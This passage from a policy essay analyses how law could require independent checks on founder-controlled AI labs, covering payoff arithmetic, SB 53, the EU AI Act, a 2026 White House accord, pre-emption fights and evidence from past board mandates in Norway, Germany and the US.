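| Lab A has a check | +$1.25bn | −$1.75bn |
| Lab A has no check | +$3bn | 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better without a check. B reasons the same way, so neither lab adopts one, although both would be $1.25 billion better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It exists when:

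a ÷ 2 < b < a + r

Here a mandate makes both labs richer only if *b* is between $0.375 billion and $2.75 billion. Above that range, each lab would adopt a check without a mandate. Below it, a mandate would make both labs poorer, though it might still be worth having for the sake of the people a disaster would harm.

A mandate removes the $2 billion that each lab fears losing to the other, but not the $0.75 billion, because customers would still have to wait longer for models. The table also leaves out control, which founders value. Zuckerberg would lose power under a mandate even if Meta's shareholders gained from it, so a founder may oppose a rule that would make his company richer.

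The mandate works less well if it doesn't cover some rivals. If a fraction *f* of the $2 billion goes to uncovered labs, each covered lab gains $1.25 billion − *f* × $2 billion. The gain disappears when *f* reaches 62.5%. Chinese developers are the obvious rivals outside American law, but as long as their models trail by several months, most customers who left one American lab would probably choose another.

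Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs could start without a law by signing a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain training runs and releases. Like many treaties, the contract would take effect only once enough labs had signed. In the example, a lab that signs gains $1.25 billion if its rival signs too, and nothing changes if its rival refuses. But if a third lab refused and the contract took effect without it, that lab could take customers from the other two. A lab that had signed could also withdraw when a stop became expensive. For these reasons, Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight needs licensing, mandatory reporting and penalties set by law.

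### What a law can require

Legal duties can reach further and further into a company's governance:

- Disclosure: the lab must publish its safety plans and report accidents, but can still run itself as it likes.
- Outside audit: somebody independent must examine the lab's claims, but can only report what is wrong.
- A board committee: particular directors must supervise safety. Whoever elects the board still chooses them.
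- A body with power over the board: the founder can no longer choose or remove every director. Of the four duties, only this one would turn a founder-controlled lab into a checked one.

A government can also reserve the power to stop a model, which lets it overrule a founder on one product without changing who runs the company.

The table places the main measures on this scale. The thresholds count operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model.

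| Measure | Furthest duty on governance | Main threshold | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500m in yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure | The same two figures | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclosure and risk assessment | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
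| FRONTIER Act, a US House bill | Disclosure, with some audits in the revised version | 10²⁶ operations | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not yet law |
| White House accord | Outside audit and a board committee | The six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 | None |

The accord is the only one of these measures that mentions a board committee, and the only one that nobody can enforce. California and New York can fine a lab, but the fines are small. The imaginary lab with $80 billion in sales lost $0.5 billion for each month of delay, so a $1 million fine would equal its losses from about an hour and a half of delay. A fine of 3% of turnover would cost the same lab $2.4 billion, almost twice the $1.25 billion a year that its check cost through delays and refusals combined.

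California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require any particular form of governance. Meta could probably comply with a framework that leaves every final decision to Zuckerberg. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not prevent a company from weakening a pledge, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

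Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, concerned audits. In its original form, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. The bills were meant to make audits more trustworthy, but would not have given auditors power over a lab's board.

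The EU goes further in one respect, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet their duties, for example by having a board committee oversee the largest risks, but it doesn't specify who should elect the committee's members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

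### The White House accord

The accord that Trump signed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and brings in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board supervises the other three layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

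The committee is to "oversee and receive reports" and make sure that the company fixes any problems, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This could give the committee real power at a company whose directors do not depend on the chief executive, but much less at Meta. A director usually counts as independent if he has no important business or family ties to the company, even if the controlling shareholder elected him and can remove him. Zuckerberg could therefore appoint a committee that meets the definition and replace its members if they blocked a model. He plausibly meant it when he called the accord "a significant positive step", since it does not reduce his control.

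The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense later. Trump has also created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, whose report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027.

None of the measures in the table requires a lab to have a body that can overrule a controlling founder. The closest thing to a legally binding check is OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general, who have no similar claim on Meta or SpaceX because neither company grew out of a charity.

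### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration then tried other routes, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband grants.

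In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia with much the same thresholds as California's law. The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure can therefore weaken state rules even without a federal statute. The administration still had no such statute in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

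Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state AI laws for three years. The two then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas make up most of what the state laws cover.

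After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, Trahan changed her approach and on 19 November published an outline that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The published descriptions include nothing about who elects a lab's directors.

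The bill will be hard to pass over the president's objections. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes normally required to end debate, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

### Proposals that go further

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI Safety Committee on its board. Its three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety, would review the company's safety rules, recommend them to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but they consider the danger serious enough to justify it. They take the departures of OpenAI's safety researchers as evidence that its nonprofit did not work.

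The safety committee Fan and Nguyen propose would make recommendations to the board, so it could not overrule a founder who controls the board. They model it on the audit committee, which has more power by law. After the accounting fraud at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee composed only of independent directors, with the power to hire, pay and dismiss the outside auditor. Even companies with a controlling shareholder must have one. Meta's audit committee can therefore keep an auditor whom Zuckerberg dislikes, at least until he replaces its members. A safety committee with the same power over evaluators would be stronger than the one they propose.

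A law could also limit how a founder chooses or replaces such members. Israel has long required listed companies to have at least two external directors, whose election normally needs support from shareholders other than the controlling one. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) proposes similar rules for America. Such rules show that a mandate can constrain a controlling founder. But the directors would answer to outside investors, who may want a model released sooner than the founder does. Someone other than investors would have to choose directors meant to guard a lab's mission.

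McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators appoint one or a few directors or observers at each AI company, never a majority. They compare this with a proposal to give bank regulators a special share in the largest banks. These directors would learn about a danger early, but the founder's directors could outvote them. Safety organisations or employees could choose some directors instead. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also discuss requiring companies to hold a federal charter to develop AI. Only companies with an approved structure could get a charter, and a regulator could revoke it if a company was unsafe. Of their ideas, only the charter could force Meta to change its governance.

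Their other suggestions would favour labs that have checks without requiring any lab to adopt them. A regulator could test these labs less often or give them more say in how the tests are designed. Governments could prefer them for contracts or let them use valuable patents and trade secrets. To make up for the check, the reward would have to offset the $0.75 billion a year that delays cost the imaginary lab. Letting the lab skip a government review that would delay each release by the same amount of time would do that. Contracts would help less. Government work brings in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and 1% of the imaginary lab's sales is $0.8 billion, most of which it would spend on doing the work.

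An exemption of this kind could leave the public no safer, because the lab's own review would only replace the government's. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that internal checks may give regulators a false sense of security. Rewarding a governance structure with an exemption makes sense only if the structure prevents accidents, and they think the evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures is still inconclusive.

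A law could also let labs choose whether to adopt a check but make it hard to abandon one. Denmark does something like this for foundations that own companies, which need official approval to change their charters. If a lab registered its trust with a public authority under such a law, its founders and employees could no longer remove the trust by themselves. This would make the lab's promises more credible, but it wouldn't solve the collective action problem, because a founder-controlled rival could choose not to register.

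### How earlier mandates worked

Governments have changed the boards of thousands of companies by law, and economists have measured the effects. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied the American rules that followed Enron. They compared companies that already had a fully independent audit committee in 2000 with companies that had to add outside directors. This gets around the problem that companies normally choose their own boards, and might add outsiders because they are struggling.

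The added outsiders changed performance very little on average, but performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and worsened at those they could not. The economists judged how easy a company was to understand partly by how many analysts followed it and how much their profit forecasts differed. AI labs would probably count as hard to understand, since even OpenAI's engineers needed two months to grasp what their agents were doing. The finding supports Fan and Nguyen's insistence on expert members. But it concerns profits, and a committee could lower profits while preventing accidents.

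Norway's quota for women on boards is the best-known case of a costly mandate, though economists dispute the cost. A 2003 law required listed companies to have at least 40% of each sex on their boards, at a time when only 9% of directors were women. Companies that had not complied by 2008 risked dissolution. In *The Changing of the Boards* (2012), Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar found that when the government announced the plan, shares in companies without female directors fell by about 3.5% relative to their industries, while shares in companies with at least one barely moved. They estimated that raising women's share of a board by ten percentage points reduced Tobin's Q by about 12%, and attributed the drop to the new directors being younger and less experienced.

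Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn re-examined the evidence in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (2022). Shares in one country tend to rise and fall together, so the price changes of a hundred companies on the same day provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations would. After allowing for this, they found no statistically significant effect on company value. They also concluded that Norway had enough qualified women to fill the board seats.

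A shortage of candidates could be a more serious problem for AI safety committees. Three-member committees at each of the seven developers compared earlier would need only 21 experts, but many people who know the field work for a lab, used to work for one, or belong to an organisation that evaluates one.

The cleanest natural experiment comes from Germany, where many companies had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform abolished this duty for smaller stock corporations founded after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded just before and after that date and finds that worker directors had no measurable effect on wages, revenue, employment or profits. If anything, companies that had them invested more in buildings and machinery.

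The German result suggests that a board mandate need not ruin a company, but that it may also achieve little. The workers' directors presumably wanted higher wages and, with a third of the board, did not get them. One or two government-appointed directors at an AI lab would hold an even smaller share of the seats. They might still prevent a rare disaster, but the German data could not show such an effect because it would not appear in most companies in most years.

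### Objections to a mandate

A company can follow a rule without serving its purpose. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, warns that rules on how AI companies organise themselves can become box-ticking exercises. Enron had an audit committee of outside directors, led by an accounting professor, and still collapsed. A rule is harder to satisfy only on paper if it gives a committee a specific decision to make, such as signing off each release or choosing the evaluator, because others can see whether the committee made that decision.

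Companies may also avoid a mandate by changing where or how they are incorporated. An American company can choose its state of incorporation, and that state's law governs its board wherever it operates. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. If Delaware required Fan and Nguyen's committee and Texas did not, founders would have one more reason to leave Delaware. Øyvind Bøhren and Siv Staubo (2014) found that half of the Norwegian companies facing the quota switched to a legal form it did not cover, though Eckbo and colleagues doubt that the quota was the reason.

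Rules that depend on where labs sell their models, as the EU's do, are harder to escape. A federal rule imposed through the stock exchanges, like the one on audit committees, would apply to Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic wherever they incorporated, but not to OpenAI or Thinking Machines Lab, which have no listed shares.

Critics also expect a mandate to protect the largest companies. If audits and a committee cost $20 million a year, that is 0.025% of sales for a lab that sells $80 billion a year and 20% for one that sells $100 million. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a similar argument about differing state rules at a December debate (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He speaks for companies that want one lenient national rule, but a fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's sales.

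Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but it can also exempt labs with powerful models. A lab that sells nothing while it develops its models, as Safe Superintelligence planned, could stay below California's $500 million revenue threshold however powerful its models became. A threshold based only on training is also imperfect because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a model can do much better if it uses more computing power on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several tests by generating between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much text.

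Government involvement carries its own risk. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a board investigation, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and the board did so within eleven days. Nvidia had no government-appointed directors. If Anthropic had had one in February 2026, the administration that was threatening the company over its limits on military use could have chosen that person.

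Long fixed terms would help keep regulators independent, as they do at the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve for 14 years. But Caputo notes that American courts have become less willing to protect officials from dismissal by the president. Independent regulators may also fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

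A more basic objection to a governance mandate is that if the law controlled what labs do, it would no longer matter who elects their directors. If a regulator tested every powerful model and could stop any of them, Zuckerberg would need its permission like everyone else. This is the best objection to a mandate, because such regulation would apply the same limits to checked and founder-controlled labs, and no one would have to guess how a director will behave. Caputo wants stronger checks inside labs but also thinks they can't replace outside regulation.

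A regulator usually learns of a problem later than people inside the company, and a rule on releases would miss accidents during training, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Laws also change with governments. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order would have made developers report on their most powerful models, but no agency had put the disclosure rules into effect when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Fan and Nguyen. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company later that year, as state officials applied charity law much older than any rule on AI.
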